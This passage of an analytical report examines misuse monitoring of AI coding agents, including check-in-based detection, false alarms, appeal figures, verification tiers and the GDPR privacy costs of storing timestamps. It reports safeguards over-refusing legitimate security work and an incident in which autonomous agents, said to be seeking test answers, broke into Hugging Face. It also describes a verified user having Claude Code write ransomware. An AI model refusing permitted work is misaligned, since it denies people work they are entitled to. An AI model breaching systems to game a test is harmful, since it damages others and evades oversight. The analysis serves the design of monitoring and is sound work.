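| False alarms per attack | 1,090 | 8 |

The intrusion detector accounts for nearly all of this improvement. By itself, it would raise 11 false alarms for each attack. Adding the check-in rule lowers that to 8 but also discards 35 of the 90 attacks the detector had found. A provider that assumed the 6.7 percent rate still applied would expect 67 false alarms and get 446.

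The smaller number of flags makes human review practical. At 15 minutes each, about 500 flags would take 125 hours. But most of the people reviewed would now be security professionals, and many would be reviewed repeatedly.

### Who gets flagged repeatedly

Suppose an ordinary user starts 20 long runs a month, and each has a 6.7 percent chance of a false alarm. If the runs were independent, the user would have a 75 percent chance of at least one flag a month. But people have habits, so the flags would fall unevenly across users. The rule would flag about 79 percent of the runs of an honest user who averages 4 check-ins, and every run of a nightly job that nobody steers.

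Many of the wrongly flagged users would be penetration testers and security researchers, because their work resembles an attack. Others would be operators of scheduled agents and experienced developers, since both groups let agents run for long stretches.

A monitor that also used timing would risk misjudging people with irregular hours, such as night-shift workers and parents who work after their children are asleep, and people who rely on assistive automation. Someone with limited hand movement might answer prompts through dictation, a switch or a small script, so their replies could be unusually slow or regular. Nobody appears to have measured how often misuse monitors flag these users.

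A low average can hide errors concentrated in a small group. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's figure that its Fable 5 model hands a request to a weaker model in under 5 percent of sessions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when Vals AI, which tests models, counted those handovers as failures, Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. Its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent, because the safeguards also cover biology and chemistry.

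### Security workers whom safeguards have blocked

No provider is known to have blocked anyone because of a check-in pattern. In the documented cases, classifiers flagged the content of the work, but those cases suggest which legitimate users another imperfect cyber monitor would harm.

In April 2026, Claude Code began refusing exploit development that it had accepted days earlier. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that the researcher Tim Becker tried to resume several sessions and got the same error each time. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes Claude Code also refusing a milder request for help finding interesting patterns in new settings for Git, a tool that tracks changes to code. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* reports that users blamed a surge of false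 positives on the classifier for Anthropic's new model.

Complaints continued after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. Matt Suiche, a security veteran, said that asking for secure code was enough to get a user "downgraded" to the weaker model, according to TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). He thought the safeguards reacted to keywords.

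OpenAI's users had similar trouble. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) collects reports from May to July by security professionals, system administrators and game designers whose Codex sessions the cyber classifier had interrupted. On July 9, an update caused Codex to misclassify ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days.

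Safeguards can also stop recurring jobs. Loukides, who writes for O'Reilly's Radar newsletter, had run an agent daily for a couple of months to summarize technology news from about a dozen sites. One day, the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's Sonnet 5 model stopped it, although neither the job nor Loukides's habits had changed.

The most serious case began in July, when an autonomous agent system broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and moved through several of its internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company tried to use AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual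 days. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* says that the blocked models were Claude Opus and Fable, and that the attack came from OpenAI models looking for the answers to a test.

Anthropic blocks some legitimate work deliberately. It sorts cyber requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and gives Fable 5 a wide "safety margin", so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Log analysis, incident response and secure coding are in the benign category, so Anthropic would count blocks like those on Hugging Face and Suiche as errors. But it classes penetration testing and bug bounties as high-risk and expects to block them on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to "known good actors". A more accurate classifier wouldn't help people doing this work, because the policy is to block it.

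Safety tests often miss harm to legitimate users. Scale Labs points out that most safety benchmarks treat any refusal as a success. Similarly, a provider that tested a check-in monitor only on attacks would not find out how many legitimate users it flags.

### What appeal figures can and can't reveal

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals succeed. The figures below come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and from the campaign site No AI Lockout, which quotes Anthropic's data. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

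| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Appeals were about three times as likely to succeed in early 2026 as in the previous half-year. This may be because Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously or banned a different mix of users. The figures cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so they don't give a separate rate for security workers.

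They also don't give a false-positive rate. The 42,000 reversals amount to 0.4 percent of bans in the period, but some honest users never appeal, and a reviewer may reject an honest user's appeal. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million accounts would have lost access by mistake. That estimate is probably far too high, because someone who creates accounts in bulk has little reason to appeal each ban. A provider could get a better estimate by having investigators review a random sample of all bans, appealed or not.

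Counting only bans also leaves out milder responses, such as a blocked request or a switch to a weaker model. Anthropic has a separate review process for some of these. In a September email, it told approved security users that they could submit a form about a suspected false positive and that staff would review the specific block (Anthropic, 2026).

### Matching the response to the cost of a mistake

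The right response depends on how much it harms an honest user and how much harm it prevents. If acting on an honest user does harm H, and acting on an attacker prevents harm B, then acting does more good than harm on average when the chance of misuse is above H / (H + B).

Suppose, using invented figures, that suspending an honest tester costs $10,000 in lost work, and that suspending an attacker prevents $40,000 of damage on average, because many attackers move to another account. Suspension is then worthwhile only if the chance of misuse is above 20 percent. If a two-hour pause on exploitation costs an honest tester $500 and prevents $20,000 of damage when the user is an attacker, it is worthwhile above about 2.4 percent. In the earlier results, a check-in flag among all runs means a 0.09 percent chance of misuse, which is too low to justify either response. A check-in flag on a run with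 intrusion activity means an 11 percent chance, which is high enough to justify the pause but not the suspension.

The table applies this reasoning to six responses. The levels of evidence are judgment calls, since no provider has published such a scale for check-ins.

| Response | What a mistake costs an honest user | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Silent logging | Some privacy, but no lost work | An unusual check-in pattern may be enough |
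| Human review | A stranger reads the work | The pattern together with intrusion activity |
| Question to the user | An interruption, or a stalled overnight run | Intrusion activity with an unclear purpose |
| Request for proof of authorization | Hours or days, and perhaps a client's confidentiality | Exploitation of systems that seem to belong to someone else |
| Limits on risky actions | Part of the job | Signs that the next action could do serious harm |
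| Suspension | All work on the account, sometimes for a whole company | Several independent signs of misuse, which a person has reviewed |

Asking the user a question takes little effort, but an attacker can lie in reply. The most useful questions have answers the provider can check, such as the name of the organization that owns the target. The agent could continue with harmless work while it waits, so that a tester who is asleep doesn't lose the whole night's progress. The answer would also be a new check-in, so the provider would have to exclude it from the pattern that prompted the question.

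An advantage of limiting risky actions is that the provider can base the limits on what the agent is about to do. For example, the provider could block an agent from copying a customer database but let it keep scanning and writing its report. This reduces the harm if the user is an attacker and lets an honest tester keep most of the day's work.

One way to handle weak alarms is to wait before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyzes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every signal, which is costly, or ignoring signals, which makes a detector useless. Waiting can allow more evidence to accumulate, but also more damage. A provider that waited a day would have been much too late to stop the three-hour cloud takeover.

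OpenAI already uses graduated responses to some suspicious activity. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, it may temporarily cut off access to its specialized cyber models if that activity passes certain thresholds. If customers attach a separate identifier to each of their users, OpenAI can cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organization may lose access. Anyone who needs access back before a seven-day period ends can contact support, but even a successful appeal may come too late for a one-week penetration test.

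For agents that take sensitive cyber actions, OpenAI also advises developers to check every tool call against the approved scope and pause ambiguous or high-risk changes for a person to review. A monitor could still flag a tester for lack of supervision even if they followed this advice, because approvals in the tester's own software might never reach OpenAI.

Users can't appeal a restriction they don't know about. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that Anthropic agreed in June to disclose when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns. According to a forum thread titled *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI similarly planned to notify Codex users whom its cyber checks had moved to another model. Notices do help attackers learn what triggers a block, which is a reason to keep logging silent and thresholds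 secret, but a weak reason to hide a restriction that stops someone's work.

### How the verification programs work

OpenAI and Anthropic both let security workers verify their identity in advance, then relax some safeguards for them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* says OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added further tiers. OpenAI now calls the program Daybreak. Anthropic introduced its Cyber Verification Program with Opus 4.7 in April and replaced its single level of access with three tiers in October. The table summarizes Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and help pages from OpenAI.

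| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Identity or business verification, and a description of the work | Incident response, malware analysis, and finding and confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, for up to 75 users | The same, plus evidence of professional testing and staff background checks | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development |
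| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, for up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government | Testing of critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Identity or organizational review | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Separate approval | Fewer refusals on more models, and access to specialized cyber models |

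The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. An established testing firm needs one credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work, such as a redacted report. In-house teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

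Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has made the wait for Red Team Access longer. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Work for clients needs additional approval. Some activities, including extortion and mass destruction of data, are prohibited in every tier. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still block permitted work.

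Individual members of Daybreak need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device for signing in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* says the identity check includes a government ID. OpenAI doesn't offer the program in every region. If someone fails verification, OpenAI's support staff can't override the result or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed access from some individuals after correcting an error in its verification process, and told them to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

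In both programs, the companies check a person's identity or an organization's record but don't verify permission for a particular target. They rely on a promise that each test is authorized. Membership is still useful evidence because it changes the base rate of misuse.

### Who gains and who loses from identity checks

Suppose that, in the invented intrusion example, 800 of the 1,000 authorized tests and 1 of the 90 attacks come from verified users. Only 0.12 percent of verified runs would then be malicious, compared with 31 percent of unverified runs. Verification would separate attacks from authorized tests far better than the check-in rule did, and the provider could leave most verified testers alone.

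If the provider also applied the check-in rule to the unverified runs, which include the 200 tests by unverified users, it would flag about 55 attacks and 89 honest tests. A flagged run would have a 38 percent chance of being misuse, well above the invented 20 percent threshold for suspension. The provider could therefore justify suspending all the flagged runs because the average benefit would outweigh the average harm, even though 62 percent of them would be honest. As verification clears more honest users, attacks make up a larger share of the unverified runs, so the honest users who remain unverified look more suspicious.

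Independent researchers are the most likely to be left without access. Individuals can't apply directly for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, so a skilled freelancer may be unable to get the tools that a mediocre firm can use. On OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, only Daybreak Red reduces refusals. Researchers may also live in an unsupported region, lack an accepted ID or need to stay anonymous because their work exposes powerful organizations.

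AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved within three hours. It calls the initial block correct and suggests that published work tied to an organization secured the quick approval. A newcomer with the same skills but no publications might have waited longer or not been approved at all.

*Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier, 2026) offers an argument for favoring professionals. Doctors and engineers know how to do great harm but seldom do it, Schneier argues, because their long training also teaches them a moral code. AI can give the same ability to people without that training. An ID check alone doesn't show whether someone has absorbed professional norms. Certifications and past client work are better evidence, which supports asking for them before unlocking exploit development.

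Schneier is much less hopeful that restricting access will stop attackers. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, he calls such controls futile, since most apply only in one country and don't cover models that people run themselves. The limits that blocked Hugging Face's defenders didn't apply to its attacker. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* cites Diana Kelley of Noma Security, who complained that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way past the safeguards.

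Anthropic's Defense Access now names incident response as a permitted use. But two days is a long time to wait during an intrusion, so companies would have to apply in advance. Cisco Talos advises security teams to track how often models refuse their requests and to plan for refusals. Verification isn't futile if it pushes some attackers toward weaker models.

Critics also doubt that the vetting is strict. Helton registered in April and was approved a few days later, with a warning that ransomware remained forbidden. Helton then had Claude Code write ransomware. Helton compared the program with the checks banks make on customers and said that the process "wasn't exactly robust". Anthropic has since added tiers and stricter checks, but a real professional can still misuse approved access. The attacker who claimed to have collected bug bounties from companies they were also extorting might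 have had the sort of public record that helps an application.

A stolen account is more dangerous if it belongs to a verified user, because the thief gets both the relaxed safeguards and the provider's trust. Both companies have tightened sign-in rules. Anthropic requires Defense Access members to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15 it will no longer allow long-lived keys. Under the seven-day rule, the stolen key that attackers used for roughly three weeks would have stopped working about two weeks sooner, unless they had also stolen its replacements.

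Stricter security can also lock out the rightful owner. OpenAI imposes a 48-hour wait on members who recover an account with a backup code, and those who lose every sign-in method and code may lose the account for good. An attacker with a stolen session or a compromised laptop can still get past a strong login, so providers have to monitor what verified users' agents do. A sudden change in a verified tester's targets would be a better reason to call that tester than an afternoon without check-ins.

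## What would collecting check-in data cost in privacy?

A provider needs a record of how someone usually works to notice when they start supervising an agent differently. Nearly everyone recorded would be an honest user, and their check-in times alone can reveal a lot about them.

### What the times reveal without any text

A developer who answers an agent about ten times a day gives the provider about 200 timestamps in 20 working days. The first and last of each day show roughly when the developer works, and a regular gap around noon is probably lunch. The hours suggest a time zone, and a sudden shift in them suggests a trip. Some patterns are more private. A developer who is always away on Friday afternoons might be at prayers, having medical treatment or working part-time.

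In a company's account, check-in times can also show how many people cover the night shift, or that a team is rushing to finish a release. The timing of a security firm's approvals might reveal which two weeks it spent testing a client's systems.

Someone who obtained the history without names might still identify the people in it. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) examined 15 months of phone location records from 1.5 million people. Four points, each an approximate place and an hour, were enough to single out 95 percent of them. Making the records coarser reduced this share only slowly. Check-ins don't include a place, so more of them would probably be needed. But an observer could find matching times in other sources, such as public code changes or a colleague's "just approved it" message.

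### Three levels of collection

The cost depends on how much the provider stores and what it connects.

| Level | Detection gain claimed | Added exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Counts within one session | None published | How closely someone supervised one job |
| Timed history for each account | None published for check-ins | Working hours, absences and habits |
| Links across accounts, with content | Attacks caught about 30 percent earlier | What people wrote, and who seems to work with whom |

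A count such as "four check-ins in four hours" reveals little about a person, especially if the provider deletes it soon after the session. But it is also weak evidence for distinguishing attackers from authorized testers. In the earlier invented example, its likelihood ratio was only 1.4.

For the second level, the companies argue that longer histories help in general. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who rewords the same prompt hundreds of times until one version gets past the safeguards. Each request might look like a single odd message unless a monitor sees the whole series. But the monitor has to read the prompts to recognize the attack, so the example isn't evidence that a history of timestamps alone would help.

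The 30 percent figure comes from the monitor that Brown and colleagues built, in which a language model reads similar requests from several accounts together. It could therefore review an honest tester's work alongside an attacker's if the two look alike. The improvement came from the content of the requests, so it doesn't justify storing check-in times as well.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI keep

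Anthropic's undated help page for consumers, *How long do you store my data?*, says that the company removes deleted chats from its storage within 30 days. In 2025, Anthropic introduced a longer retention period for users who let it train on their data. Its undated page for businesses, *How long do you store my organization's data?*, sets a 30-day limit for the API but lets other products keep conversations until the customer deletes them.

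Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider discards prompts and outputs once it has responded. OpenAI promises this to eligible API customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on August 19. The OpenAI retention periods marked "2025" below come from its 2025 documentation and may have changed.

| Customer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
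|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Deleted chats: within 30 days. De-identified copies for training, if allowed: up to 5 years | Deleted chats: within 30 days (2025) |
| Business, standard API | Prompts and outputs: within 30 days | Abuse-monitoring logs: up to 30 days (2025) |
| Business, zero retention | Nothing after the response, though the most capable models normally require 30 days | Nothing after the response |
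| Main safety exceptions | Flagged content: up to 2 years. Safety scores of flagged chats: up to 7 years | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse, even under zero retention |

Anthropic's 30-day retention requirement took effect on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, it now applies to six models. The company added the latest two, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9. Some eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention.

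These periods apply mainly to prompts and outputs, and the terms contain much less about timestamps. Even under zero retention agreements, Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may also keep usage statistics if a customer turns on metrics in Claude Code. A provider could arguably store a list of check-in times without breaking a promise that covers only prompts and responses, though this would surprise many customers.

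Anthropic's hosted agents are an exception to zero retention. Unless the customer hosts the agents itself, Anthropic keeps their session histories, including timestamped messages and tool confirmations, until the customer deletes them.

### Detection over days and weeks without stored data

Under zero retention, a monitor can still see the conversation so far, because a request normally includes it, but it loses access to other conversations. Suppose an attacker approves exploitation on Monday, the use of stolen passwords on Thursday and the theft of data a week later, each in a new conversation. A monitor without any memory couldn't link the three requests or calculate the time between them.

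If the provider kept only the times, it would know that something happened on those three days but couldn't read what the person had approved. It would have to label each event when it arrived, for example as an approval before exploitation, and keep the label. A label is more useful for detection than a time, but it also reveals more about the user.

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that business customers objected to Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule. Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed similar compromises. In both, automated systems look for patterns across many interactions, while the content stays in storage the customer controls or, in one OpenAI version, is encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

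The two systems differ in who receives the alerts. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards sends them to the customer. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, says the alerts contain neither prompts nor responses, and Anthropic's staff can't review the content. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing also tells OpenAI each alert's category and severity, which the company can use to decide whether to act against the customer. This makes OpenAI's design more useful when the customer is the attacker, while Anthropic's works well when the customer is the victim, for example of a stolen key.

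Both may still miss slow or scattered campaigns. Anthropic says its system analyzes "a rolling window of traffic" but doesn't give the window's length. It also says the system can look across accounts, but not whether those accounts can belong to different customers. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's own deployment of Claude, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays in its environment. An attacker who used Claude through both could leave part of the evidence with each company.

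### What European law settles

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers information about anyone who can be identified by means reasonably likely to be used. In *Worten* (2013), a case under the GDPR's predecessor, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a record of when employees started work, took breaks and finished was personal data. A history of one person's check-ins is much the same kind of record. Replacing the person's name with a code doesn't change that if the provider can still match the code to an account.

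The provider also needs a legal basis under the GDPR for collecting the data. Consent would be a poor choice because attackers could refuse. Legitimate interests is a likelier basis. It applies if the provider has a lawful purpose, needs the data to achieve it, and shows that users' interests and rights don't outweigh that purpose. The GDPR's explanatory text names fraud prevention and network security as possible legitimate interests. Users can object, and the provider must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

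Under the principle of data minimization, a provider may collect only the data it needs for its purpose. If a count of check-ins works as well as a record of when each one happened, the provider should collect only the count. It also can't keep data in identifiable form for longer than it needs to.

Scoring people on their check-in habits would be profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates a person's characteristics, such as their work performance or behavior. Profiling is legal under the same conditions as other processing of personal data. Stricter limits apply to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. These are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person must be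 able to contest it and have a human intervene.

### What is still open to argument

A provider would find it hardest to prove that it needs a timed history of every user, because no published study shows that check-in timing improves detection. Researchers need data to find out whether timing helps, but a small trial with hired testers who agree to take part would be much easier to defend than collection from everyone.

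It's also debatable which responses count as significant. Someone who loses the account they use for work can make a strong case that the effect was significant, but someone whose single request fails probably can't. Adding a human reviewer may not avoid the limits on automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. A suspended user could argue that a reviewer who accepts nearly every flag relies just as heavily on the score.

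Check-in histories could also suggest someone's religion or health, for example through regular Friday absences. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data can receive the GDPR's stricter protection for sensitive information even if it reveals such information only indirectly. A provider could reply that it never tries to explain anyone's absences, but a critic could answer that anyone who obtains the history could draw the inference.

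The provider's legal role is also unclear. Anthropic describes itself as a data processor for its API, meaning it handles personal data on a customer's behalf. If it used check-in times for its own purposes, to judge whether the customer is an attacker, it could become a controller and be directly responsible for justifying the collection.

### When the employer can read the log

Employers can hold far more check-in data than providers do. Anthropic's Compliance API, which gives a company access to records of its staff's use of Claude, keeps an activity feed for six years. It also keeps transcripts of Claude Code sessions on employees' machines for six years unless the company sets another period. The standard limit for API content is 30 days.

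Enterprise Frontier Safeguards has a similar side effect. It keeps conversations away from Anthropic's staff by storing them with the customer, who is often the user's employer. That may be worse for an employee, because a manager might care that they took 40 minutes to answer an agent, while Anthropic doesn't. The employer could also start using data it collected for security to measure productivity.

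European law limits how employers can collect this data. Under the GDPR, they can seldom rely on an employee's consent, because refusing could put the employee's job at risk. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favor of an engineer whose employer had monitored his work messaging account and fired him for using it for personal messages. It found that the national courts hadn't properly examined whether he had been warned, how far the monitoring went, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

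Countries can add their own rules. In Germany, a works council, which represents a company's employees, has a say when the company introduces technology that can monitor their behavior or performance. A log of reply delays would very likely qualify, even if the employer wanted it only to find stolen accounts.

### Why group statistics can't name an attacker

Anthropic's Clio system, which the company described in 2024, lets analysts study usage without seeing individual conversations. A model summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another check looks for any remaining private details.

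A system like this could supply the missing baseline for check-ins. It might show, for example, that half of the people doing authorized penetration tests reply within four minutes. The provider could publish that figure without exposing anyone.

Clio couldn't show the provider which tester to investigate. Suppose the minimum group size is 500 accounts and an attacker uses three. If those accounts form their own group, Clio discards it. If they join a group of 600 similar accounts, they make up 0.5 percent of it and hardly affect the average. Lowering the minimum to three would reveal them, but it would also expose every group of three legitimate accounts.

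Anthropic has used Clio to find coordinated misuse, including a network of accounts that produced spam. But to ban the accounts in such a network, a provider needs a record of which accounts belong to the group. Once investigators can use that record, the minimum group size no longer protects the members' privacy.

### Rounding the times

Rounding the timestamps seems an obvious compromise. The table rounds every timestamp in the invented log from the first section down to the hour. In that log, a person checked in at 09:00:30, 12:10:00, 12:40:00 and 12:53:30.

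| Feature | Exact times | Rounded times |
|---|---|---|
| Number of check-ins | 4 | 4 |
| Reply delays | 10 seconds, 6 minutes, 90 seconds | All zero |
| Gaps between check-ins | 3 hours 9.5 minutes, 30 minutes, 13.5 minutes | 3 hours, zero, zero |
| Check-ins within five minutes of a new phase | 3 | Apparently 4 |
| Other accounts that match by chance | Fewer than 1 | About 5,000 |

The last row is calculated for an observer who knows the four times to the minute and searches 100,000 other accounts, whose users are assumed to check in at random about once an hour. The chance that any given account has a check-in in each of those four minutes is about one in 13 million. If the times are rounded to the hour, an account matches if it has at least one check-in between 9 and 10 and at least three between 12 and 1, and about 5 percent of accounts would match by chance.

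Rounding therefore hides this person well for one day, but it also erases the reply delays and makes the interruption at 12:40 look like a decision about a new phase. The privacy gain also shrinks with each day of data. If the observer learned four similar times each day, about 260 accounts would still match after two days, 13 after three and fewer than one after four. The number would fall more slowly for real users because they have habits, but a long history would still identify them and show their working hours.

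A provider could protect privacy better by storing elapsed times instead of clock times. It could record that a reply came "1 to 10 minutes" after the agent stopped and "at a change of phase", then discard the time of day. That would keep the features most relevant to the known attacks while hiding the user's time zone and when they take lunch.

### Where the other safeguards fall short

Software on the user's device could calculate those features and send only the results, so the provider would never receive the exact times. This works for honest users, but attackers can change the software on their own devices to report results that look normal.

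The provider could instead do the calculation in a sealed part of its own servers. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali proposes combining encryption with remote attestation, which lets outsiders check what software a server is running. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Attestation also can't show that a person clicked "approve", because an attacker's program can send a fake click to software that passes attestation.

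Short retention limits how much a thief or a curious employee can find, but flagged users lose much of that protection. Under terms like Anthropic's, a flag could extend storage from 30 days to two years. This could affect data from many legitimate runs, since the check-in rule in the earlier base-rate example flagged 67,000 of them in every million runs. Courts can also order providers to keep data they would otherwise delete. In 2025, a US court temporarily ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted ChatGPT conversations in a copyright lawsuit involving The New York Times.

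Providers can also restrict who sees the data. Anthropic says only a small set of approved reviewers can read retained conversations, and a tamper-proof log records every access. OpenAI's new system goes further by hiding even flagged content from its staff, so they can't clear an honest user by reading the work. That user may have to share the content to win an appeal, which a penetration tester's contract with a client might forbid.

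Outside auditors could check whether a provider keeps these promises by inserting marked test records, confirming that the records disappear on schedule, and comparing the access log with the reviewers' assigned cases. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could yet verify OpenAI's central claim, because the company hadn't published the technical details. An audit of a check-in monitor should also test whether it catches attacks that the provider's other monitors miss. If it doesn't, the provider has no good reason to keep the data, even if the data is well protected.
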